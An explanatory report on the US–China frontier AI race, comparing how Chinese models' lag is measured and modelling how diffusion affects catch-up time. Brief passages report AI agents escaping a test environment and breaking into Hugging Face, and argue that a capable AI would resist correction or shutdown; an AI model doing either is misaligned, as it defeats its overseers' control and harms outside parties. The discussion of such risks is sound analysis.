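# Whether a lead in frontier AI is a safety risk, and how technology diffusion shapes the US–China race

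## What a lead in AI means and why it is disputed

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and American companies are ahead. The frontier means the most capable AI models at a given date and the developers that build them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. Many people in Washington regard the lead as a matter of national security and want to widen it. Some researchers think the race could end in catastrophe, and by September 2026 the heads of several leading companies wanted developers to slow down together. Both camps appeal to safety, but they disagree about how a lead affects the country that holds it and its rival.

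### The developers and what they build

The main American developers are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, also called xAI. China's developers include large technology firms such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and a handful of startups, namely DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu, also called Z.ai (GLM). According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the six leading Chinese companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in late 2026 the best public American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on an index that the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

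All of these models are very large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a word in a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the weights to make the right answer slightly more likely. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but is not much use as an assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into one by showing it examples of good answers, then setting it tasks such as programming problems and reinforcing the behaviour that led to success. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026,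 while pretraining's share would fall from 67% to 7%.

Computing power, or compute, is the main input. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, defines it as the chips, data centres and electricity that a developer uses. The model divides compute among serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. Because all three draw on the same chips, compute used for safety research is not available for developing the next model, and much of the worry about racing is about this trade-off.

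A trained model is a file of weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run it. Most of the Chinese companies release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and alter. The leading American developers mostly keep their best weights secret, but a rival may still steal the file, train its own model on the secret model's answers, or read about the methods behind it. Chips are harder to get, because someone has to manufacture them and agree to sell or rent them.

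### Gap, lag and catch-up time

People who say that America is "six months ahead" may mean any of three quantities. The capability gap is the difference in ability between leader and follower at one date, measured in points on a test or index. The calendar lag, which is the leader's lead, is the time since the leader had the follower's current ability. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to match the leader if the leader stopped improving today.

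Since September 2024, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI builds from many tests. Suppose the leader stands at 167 and the follower at 160. The capability gap is 7 points. At 14 points a year, the leader passed 160 six months ago, so the calendar lag is six months.

If the leader stops and the follower keeps gaining 14 points a year, the follower draws level in six months, so the catch-up time equals the lag. But if half of the follower's progress came from its own research and half from the leader, catching up would take longer, because the follower would have less and less to learn from a leader that had stopped. It would take a full year if the leader's contribution ended at once, or a little over eight months if that contribution shrank in proportion to the remaining gap.

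Catch-up time can be longer or shorter than the lag. Gan assumes a follower that is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up. Both figures are judgments taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured the second. If the same follower were still six months behind but had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months in Gan's model.

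In real data, too, the size of the gap does not reliably indicate the length of the lag. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones from January 2026 on and found an average gap of 8 points and an average lag of four months. At 14 points a year, 8 points would correspond to nearly seven months. The likely reason for the difference is that the frontier moves in jumps. A new release adds several points to the gap overnight, while the lag grows only a day at a time.

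Diffusion is the passage of knowledge or technology from a leading developer or country to a follower, and the follower in the example depended on it. Adoption, the spread of AI use through firms, government and the armed forces within a country, is separate, although some authors, including Qian, also call it diffusion. A country could trail at the frontier and still use AI in more of its factories than the leader does. Qian complains that people in the American debate confuse the contest at the frontier with the contest over adoption, and treat any Chinese strength in one as proof that the United States is losing the other.

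### Why a few months might matter

A six-month lead is short in most industries. The argument that it matters in AI rests on two further ideas: artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as capable people do, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task. AI systems already help with AI research. If they come to do most of it, progress could speed up sharply, and a six-month lead would then mean a much larger gap in capability. In Gan's scenario, going from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months at full speed, and half of that progress happens in the last three months. When the leader finished, a rival six months behind would be less than halfway there. These figures are assumptions, and real progress may be nothing like them.

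A lead of that kind might give its holder a decisive advantage, large enough to impose its will on all rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects the ways writers imagine this happening. For example, an AI might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design a missile defence that nothing gets through. Either would make the enemy's nuclear deterrent ineffective. The political scientist James Fearon, whom the paper also cites, thinks countermeasures to such schemes would work even against a superintelligence.

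The other danger is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Developers train a model by rewarding its behavior, but they know much less about why it behaves that way, so a capable system may end up with goals that nobody intended. Such a system would have reason to resist correction, because being switched off would keep it from achieving almost any goal. How likely this is remains controversial. Rendall and colleagues report a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. If people did lose control, it would hardly matter which country had been ahead.

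### How the race became a political idea

ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, weeks after the United States introduced its first export controls on advanced chips. At the time, some experts put the American lead at three years or more (Chow, 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*).

Two years later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed making the race government policy. The commission reports to Congress on what trade with China means for national security, according to its *2024 Executive Summary* (2024). On 19 November 2024 it made 32 recommendations. MeriTalk reported that the first was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program", named after the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, to race to AGI and acquire it.

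In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. The company said it had cost about $6 million to train. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips, lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day, and the investor Marc Andreessen described R1 as a Sputnik moment. The White House later titled its AI plan "Winning the Race". According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

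By July 2026, after new models from Moonshot AI and Alibaba, Chow wrote that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. (Alibaba owns Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, as the article acknowledges.) But Moonshot's Kimi K3, which ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis' index that month, had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

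On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,134 signatures according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for pacing AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signatories were asking for the tools, not yet for a slower pace. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow down jointly, warning in an essay that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk backed him.

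Trump refused the next day. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, and he later dismissed the companies' fears as a hoax, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. In the same remarks, however, he conceded that the authorities "can put guardrails" on the technology, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*. His own officials had already held models back. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of a third.

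### Four claims

Much of this dispute is about values or whom to trust with power, but it also depends on four factual claims that evidence can help assess.

*Racing makes developers careless.* A developer that fears being overtaken has a reason to skimp on work that does not improve its next model. The people who signed the July letter wrote of intense pressure on each company and each country not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem, in which all the labs might prefer to slow down but none can risk going first. In a post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed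 for much longer. Sacks replied to Amodei that a worried company can slow down without anyone's permission, and that liability for a damaging cyberattack already gives it a motive. OpenAI did pause part of its development after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Testimony about pressure, even from insiders, does not show that the pressure made developers less careful. Showing that would take evidence that developers test less or release sooner when a rival is close.

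*A large lead alarms rivals.* International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which one country's effort to make itself safe provokes a response that leaves both worse off. Rendall and colleagues point out that states have gone to war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They also give reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI. Governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the US and China both have nuclear weapons. The alarm depends on how large the rival believes the capability gap is, and AI capabilities are much harder to measure than missile stockpiles.

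*A lead gives time for safety.* Amodei argues for combining a slowdown at home with measures to hold China back, because democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. The relevant measure of a lead here is how long the follower would take to catch up. The argument also assumes that the leader is willing to give up some of its lead for safety. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that larger is always better. That is only a handful of conversations, but if no lead ever feels sufficient, the leader will use the extra time to extend its lead.

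*A lead leaks away before it can be used.* Some writers cited by Rendall and colleagues expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* considers all the routes by which American work reaches Chinese developers, and roughly estimates that they are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow that work. The evidence for this estimate is thin, but if it is roughly right, it is a problem for both camps. A country that loses half its lead to its rival will struggle to turn the rest into dominance, unless progress becomes so fast that a few months suffice, so its rival has less to fear. But a follower that gets so much from the leader will also slow down somewhat when the leader does, so the leader would give up less by slowing down than the slogan about winning implies.

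## How far Chinese models trail American ones

In April 2026 Stanford's annual AI Index concluded that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. About two weeks later a US government testing centre put China's best model eight months behind. Both had good data, but much of the disagreement comes from Stanford measuring the gap in percentages and the government measuring it in months. Most of the rest comes from the choice of tests.

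### From index points to months

Epoch AI computes a calendar lag from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It takes the best Chinese model's score on a given day and counts the time since the best American model last scored no higher. Scores within one point of each other count as equal.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scores 151.6 in Epoch AI's table. The best American model in the autumn of 2025 was GPT-5, at about 150, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.5, on 18 November. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind when it came out.

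A quicker way to estimate the lag is to divide the gap in points by the frontier's rate of progress. At about 15 points a year, a gap of 8 points equals 6.4 months. But the result depends heavily on the day it is calculated. When Kimi K2.6 came out, the best American model was 6.1 points ahead, or 4.9 months. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and the gap rose to nearly 7.8 points, or 6.2 months, although the calendar lag had grown by only three days.

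Epoch AI gets its average lag of seven months by repeating the lookup for every day since 2023, with results ranging from four to 14 months. The lag reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The data behind the average end in December 2025. No Chinese model had by then passed OpenAI's o3, released eight months earlier, but several had by April 2026.

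Epoch AI's more recent figure, the average lag of four months since January 2026, is for open-weight models rather than Chinese ones. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, and Epoch AI notes that the two gaps are very similar. Still, some of China's best models are closed, so the open-weight lag may slightly overstate the Chinese lag.

The measured lag also depends on where the counting starts. On the same day as Kimi K2.6, Alibaba released a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max, which scored 150.2, practically the same as GPT-5. Counting from GPT-5's release in August 2025 puts Alibaba more than eight months behind. Epoch AI's method counts from the day an American model clearly passed GPT-5, which gives five months. Neither method is wrong, but people quote both figures as "the lag", and they can differ by three months for the same model.

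The scores are also uncertain. The confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which would put the lag anywhere from more than eight months to zero. The real uncertainty about the lag is probably much smaller. The intervals of the leading American models stretch upwards by a similar amount, which suggests that much of the uncertainty is about the scale all the models share rather than which model is ahead. Even so, a change of a month or so between readings means little.

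### Why the percentages look so small

Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena uses the votes to calculate chess-style ratings. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview had 1,464, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The difference is 39 points, or 2.7%.

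The percentage gap between Arena ratings means very little, because the ratings have no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, each model's chance of winning a vote would stay the same, but the gap would drop to 1.6%. The gap in points is meaningful because, on the usual chess scale, a 39-point lead implies that people prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that in May 2023 the best American model had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese one fewer than 1,000. A 300-point lead implies a preference rate of about 85%.

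Chinese models have closed much of the gap on Arena, but Arena measures which answers its voters prefer, and their questions may no longer be hard enough to separate the best models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, shows how far votes and hard tests can diverge. It ranked first on Arena for web page design, with 1,679 points against 1,631 for Claude Fable 5. But on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, it solved about 39%, while some American models came close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontier code*.

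Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, measures the gap using LiveBench, a test with right and wrong answers. It reported that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 10% to 15% over the year before May 2026, then by 9% in May and 6% in June (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). On 5 October it reported a gap of 3%, after DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model (*US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, The Straits Times).

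Scores like these do have a zero, but they also have a ceiling, and near the ceiling a percentage gap can shrink even if nobody is catching up. Suppose that a model's odds of solving a question (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure) triple every six months, and that Chinese models always stay exactly six months behind:

| Time | American score | Chinese score | Chinese shortfall | Lag |
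|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 25% | 50% | 6 months |
| After 6 months | 75% | 50% | 33% | 6 months |
| After 12 months | 90% | 75% | 17% | 6 months |
| After 18 months | 96.4% | 90% | 6.7% | 6 months |
| After 24 months | 98.8% | 96.4% | 2.4% | 6 months |

The shortfall falls from 50% to 2.4% while the follower gains no time at all.

I would be too quick to dismiss the LiveBench result on these grounds, however, if its scores were all there was to go on.

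In the table, a shortfall of about 3% appears only once both models score well above 90%, but the real scores are 83.4 and 81.1. If all the questions were equally hard, those two models would be about a month apart at the table's pace. But a real test mixes easy questions with very hard ones, so scores bunch together well short of 100 once both models can do the easy questions and neither can do the very hard ones. Without results for each question, nobody can tell how far the small gap reflects this bunching rather than DeepSeek's skill. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese, and Bloomberg Intelligence's own analyst, Robert Lea, cautioned that such rankings shift.

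### What the government testers found

The eight-month figure comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US Commerce Department. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. CAISI then estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the right and wrong answers. Hard tasks still separate models that all solve the easy ones, so this method is much less vulnerable to ceilings than an average score.

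On the resulting scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times as high. (Stanford's way of computing percentages would turn this into a gap of 57.5%.)

People can disagree about how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 because the gap varies by test. Both scored 96% on a Princeton mathematics contest, which on its own would suggest that DeepSeek had caught up. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-5.5 scored 96% and DeepSeek 90%. The gap was much larger on PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, where GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek 44%. On a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and DeepSeek 32%.

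DeepSeek's own results put its model about level with American models that were two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Two of the tests CAISI used, including PortBench, were not public, so developers could not have trained on the questions. A public test is easier to prepare for, whether the developer does so deliberately or the questions turn up in its training data. The forum post *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model* describes the same pattern in a model that Zhipu released in June 2026: the harder a test was to target, the worse the model did. The post suggests that the cause may be distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a more capable one, and argues that distilled models do better on tests than on unusual real tasks. If so, public tests make the gap look smaller than it is. Developers also choose which results to publish. According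 to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot reported, and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

CAISI's figure also has weaknesses. It gives five subjects equal weight, so the single hacking test probably counts for more than any one of the three mathematics tests, and CAISI had to estimate DeepSeek's hacking score from a sample of the tasks. CAISI also counts the lag from GPT-5's release, which makes it longer than it would be by Epoch AI's method. On Epoch AI's index, American models did not clearly surpass GPT-5 until November 2025, so its method would put a model that equalled GPT-5 in late April 2026 a little over five months behind. This difference in method may explain most of the gap between the two organisations' estimates.

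The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* argues that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI's chart shows the American lead widening, whereas the private firm Artificial Analysis found a roughly constant gap. The suspicion is reasonable, since CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls on chips. The direction of any bias is less clear, because a large lag suggests that the controls work and a small one is an argument for tightening them. CAISI did commit to its set of tests before it saw the results. Its other evaluations also found that Chinese models trail American ones, but they don't establish by how many months. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model in November 2025 but still behind the American leaders, and CAISI (2026) reached a similar verdict on GLM-5.2 in July.

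Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag in hacking ability alone. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives more detail in his newsletter, *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). On 70 tests of narrow skills, GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell somewhere between American models from August and November 2025. The lag was somewhat longer on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack from start to finish.

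After Kimi K3's release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that an American lead of six to 12 months might have collapsed. The British and American institutes tested the model together within days, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated it "significantly below" the newest American models at hacking. In one test, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2% and took full control in 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 averaged 32.2% and never took full control. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

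The American models had their safeguards switched off for these tests, so the comparison is a fair measure of ability, but ordinary customers cannot get that performance. Converting the scores into a lag in months would require knowing when an American model first reached 32.2%. The scores do show that Kimi K3 had not caught up in every area.

### Unreleased models and prices

All of these measurements compare models that developers have released, or at least given to testers, but a developer may use its best model internally for months before anyone outside can test it. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum comment from spring 2026, tried to adjust for this delay. On Artificial Analysis' index, Kimi K2.6 scored 54 and the slightly older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53, which suggested a lag of less than two months. But Anthropic had been using a stronger model, Mythos,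 internally since February, and the commenter guessed that Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. The commenter therefore put the true lag at about six months.

The six-month figure relies on a guess about Moonshot's schedule, so it is a guess too. The underlying point is sound, and it matters for the argument that AI will speed up AI research, because developers can use their unreleased models for that research. The comparison also depends heavily on the index. Epoch AI ranks the same two models in the opposite order, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 155.3 and Kimi K2.6 at 151.6.

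Chinese models compare better with American ones on price. Measures of the capability lag compare the best models regardless of running cost, but many users care more about value for money. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price that it could find. On tasks that both could solve, DeepSeek's model was cheaper in five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Axios reported that Kimi K3 finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's general ranking at a 40% lower cost. A company choosing a model for routine work might reasonably see no American lead. Fears about superintelligence and decisive advantage, however, concern the most capable model, whatever its price.

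### The readings of late 2026

Artificial Analysis has changed the scale of its index, so its scores from June and late November 2026 can't be compared directly. The gap was 5 points in June, when Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56 and GLM-5.2 scored 51, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, and 18 points in November, when the scores were 65 and 47. The change of scale also explains why the Chinese scores fell although the models were not getting worse. Kimi K2.6 scored 54 in the spring, GLM-5.2 led all open-weight models with 51 in June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro led the Chinese models with 47 in November. Tom's Hardware notes that the latest revision added tests on which Chinese models do slightly worse, including one of how often a model makes things up.

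Some of the widening is probably real, because American developers also released much stronger models in the autumn. Expressing the 18 points as a time lag would require the release date of the first American model that scores 47 on the new version of the index.

The same article forecasts that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. The forecast starts from Mozilla's estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind in September (Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives a single figure in its headline) and assumes that tighter limits on chips and distillation will slow Chinese developers. The article also cites a comparison by Epoch AI that puts GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic has since released a stronger model, but GLM 5.3 is not the best Chinese model either.

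The evidence at the end of November 2026 suggests that publicly available Chinese models trail American ones by four to nine months, most likely six or seven. Open-weight models trailed by an average of four months earlier in the year, but the autumn's American releases make a lag that short less likely now. A nine-month lag is plausible only if the new restrictions have already had most of their effect. The lag is probably shorter for everyday questions and web design, and longer for difficult mathematics and hacking. Counting American developers' unreleased models may add some months, but nobody outside the companies can say how many.

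## How a follower catches up: a worked model

American developers are probably six or seven months ahead of Chinese developers. If the Americans stopped, the Chinese developers would probably need longer than that to catch up, because they would have less and less left to learn from the Americans. Gan turns this idea into an equation, and its solution shows which policies would lengthen a lead and which would barely change it.

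### The follower's equation

Let F be the leader's capability and F_B the follower's, on the same scale, so that the capability gap is G = F − F_B. In the simplest version of Gan's model, the follower's speed in points a month is

a + δG

The first term, a, is what the follower gains from its own research alone. The second term is diffusion, and δ (delta) is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. (It is unrelated to the δ in CAISI's testing formula.) If δ is 0.1, a follower 10 points behind gains one point a month from diffusion, and a follower two points behind gains 0.2. A follower that has caught up gains nothing from diffusion and has to rely on its own research.

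Gan's full equation lets the follower's own research speed up:

dF_B/dt = a_B · e^(γ_B t) · φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ · max(F − F_B, 0)

The left side is the follower's speed at time t (in months). On the right, a_B sets the initial speed of the follower's own research, and e^(γ_B t) is the growth of its research capacity, at the rate γ_B, as it acquires more chips. The function φ (phi) measures how productive research is when models of a given capability help with it. On Gan's capability scale, zero is AI that automates machine learning engineering, and one is AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that research becomes ten times as productive between the two. The last term is diffusion again, and the max keeps it from turning negative if the follower takes the lead. Without the two growth factors, the first term is the constant a, and the equation can be solved by hand.

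### Why catching up takes longer than the lag

Suppose the leader halts when the gap is G₀. From then on the gap shrinks at the follower's speed:

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

It helps to add the constant a/δ to the gap. The sum, G + a/δ, shrinks at the constant rate δ, so it decays exponentially, and after t months the gap is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) · e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower draws level when G(t) reaches zero. Solving for that date gives Gan's formula for the catch-up time:

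T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

ln is the natural logarithm, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. If u is 3, the follower was gaining three points from the leader for every point from its own research.

The calendar lag is easier to find. If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, both countries were moving at a + δG₀ points a month, so the leader had passed the follower's present level G₀/(a + δG₀) months earlier. Dividing the catch-up time by this lag leaves an expression in u alone:

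T*/lag = (1 + u) · ln(1 + u)/u

Without diffusion, the two times are equal, so the ratio is 1. If diffusion supplies half of the follower's progress, u is 1 and the ratio is 1.39. The ratio rises with u because a follower that does hardly any research of its own takes a very long time to close the last part of the gap.

Gan's follower has a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months, so the ratio of catch-up time to lag is two, which requires a u of about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies u/(1 + u), or about 80%, of the follower's progress, and δ is ln(4.9)/12, or about 0.13 a month.

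On the Epoch Capabilities Index, six months of progress at the frontier is worth about 7 points. A follower with these proportions would earn 0.24 points a month from its own research and, until the halt, 0.93 points from the leader. After the halt it would slow down as follows:

| Months since the halt | Gap (points) | Monthly gain from diffusion | Monthly gain from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
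| 0 | 7.0 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

The follower covers more than two thirds of the distance in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

### The lead while both keep moving

If the leader carries on at a constant speed ν (nu), the gap grows by ν each month and shrinks by a + δG. It stops changing when the two are equal, at a size that Gan gives in the paper's equation 10:

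G* = (ν − a)/δ

A wider gap brings more diffusion and so narrows again, and a narrower gap brings less and so widens. Gan leaves this result in points. Dividing it by the leader's speed, a step the paper does not take, gives the steady lead in months:

steady lead = (1 − a/ν)/δ

In the example, the follower's own research runs at about 20% of the leader's speed, so the formula gives the six-month lead assumed at the start. If the leader's government could stop the follower's research entirely, a would be zero and the steady lead would be 1/δ, or about 7.5 months, only a month and a half longer. The follower would rely only on the leader's ideas, but would still get them after about the same delay. Halving δ instead would give a steady lead of 12 months.

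Halving δ always doubles the steady lead. Stopping the follower's own research divides the lead by the share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion. The lead grows by a quarter if that share is 80%, but would double if it were 50%. The case for guarding American methods before restricting Chinese research therefore depends heavily on the 80% figure.

The longer lead would also take time to appear. The difference between the present lead and its new resting size shrinks at the rate δ, so slower diffusion also slows the adjustment. If δ were halved, the lead would grow from six months to a little over nine after a year.

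The follower's own research matters much more once the leader has stopped. Gan calculates that a 10% cut in either a or δ then adds about 0.6 months to a catch-up time of 12 months. While the leader keeps moving, the same cut adds 0.7 months to the steady lead if made in δ, but only 0.15 if made in a. A follower with no research of its own would never quite reach a halted leader. On these numbers, export controls that slowed Chinese research would do little to lengthen the American lead, but they would give American developers more time if they decided to stop.

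A follower gains nothing from diffusion once it draws level with the leader. Gan shows that it can therefore overtake only if its own research moves it forward faster than the leader is moving. In the example, the leader could slow to about a fifth of its former speed and stay ahead indefinitely. The follower would slow down too. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* expects the same of China if American companies slow down.

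A leader that slowed down could stay ahead but would have less time to spare. If it halved its speed, the gap would eventually fall from 7 points to 2.6. That would still be a lead of four and a half months at the new pace, but the catch-up time would have dropped from 12 months to less than seven.

The leader's margin against being overtaken looks even larger in Gan's full model. At full speed the leader spends half of its compute on making models more capable, and it could cut that share to 0.86% of its compute and still stay ahead. At the same date and capability, the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed. Gan also assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research, so the leader can match that 13% with less than 2% of its usual research compute. If the leader cuts its research share to 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

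### How far to trust the numbers

The algebra is easy to check, but the inputs are guesses by the AI Futures Project. Its forecasters put the American lead at "about 4-8 months" and expect China to need longer than that to catch up, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms Americans discovered. Gan calculates from the lag and the catch-up time that diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress. The forecasters had already assumed heavy diffusion when they estimated the catch-up time, so the 80% figure is not independent evidence of it.

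The result also depends on where in the range of four to eight months the lag lies. Gan calculates diffusion's share for both ends of the range, with the catch-up time fixed at 12 months, and the steady-lead formula supplies the last two columns:

| Calendar lag | Diffusion's share of progress | δ per month | Steady lead without own research | Steady lead with δ halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 94% | 0.24 | 4.3 months | 8 months |
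| 6 months | 80% | 0.13 | 7.5 months | 12 months |
| 8 months | 58% | 0.07 | 13.7 months | 16 months |

The evidence from late 2026 supports a lag of seven months about as well as one of six, and Epoch AI and CAISI disagree by well over a month. With a seven-month lag, stopping the follower's research would give a lead of 10 months instead of 7.5.

Better measurements of the lag would not settle the matter either, because a steady lag of six months is compatible with any mixture of diffusion and the follower's own research. If diffusion supplied 20% of the follower's progress instead of 80%, the catch-up time would be 6.7 months instead of 12, but nobody could tell the two cases apart while both countries kept moving steadily. A sudden leap by the leader might reveal the difference, because the extra gap fades at the rate δ whatever the follower's own research is doing. Half of the extra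 gap would be gone after about five months with 80% diffusion and after 21 months with 20%. But both sides release models so irregularly that the test would probably need years of data.

A rough check against compute suggests that 12 months is too long. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research achieves as much as the leader could with 1.7% of its compute. Chinese developers have had a larger share of the leader's compute than that. An older post, the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, put OpenAI at 5% to 10% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek at barely 1%, or a tenth to a fifth as much. If DeepSeek used its chips as well as OpenAI did, its own research would move at roughly 30% to 45% of the leader's pace under Gan's assumption about compute and speed.

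Gan also ran the model for two followers whose own research runs at 27% and 42% of the leader's pace, still with a six-month lag. The slower one catches up in 9.1 months and initially gets 61% of its progress from diffusion. The faster one catches up in 7.6 months and initially gets 41% from diffusion. Chinese developers may well be less efficient than American ones, but a catch-up time of 12 months would require them to be so inefficient that they got about a tenth as much out of each chip. Eight or nine months seems more plausible. Diffusion would then supply about half of Chinese progress, and stopping China's own research would lengthen the steady lead about as much as halving diffusion would.

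The constant-speed formulas ignore acceleration, which is the main reason to care about a short lead. Suppose both countries' research speeds doubled every year, with δ at 0.13 and the follower's own research still at a fifth of the leader's pace. The steady lead would then be 4.8 months instead of six, but the gap in points would double every year. The lead could therefore look stable or even short in months while the difference in what the two countries' models can do became enormous.

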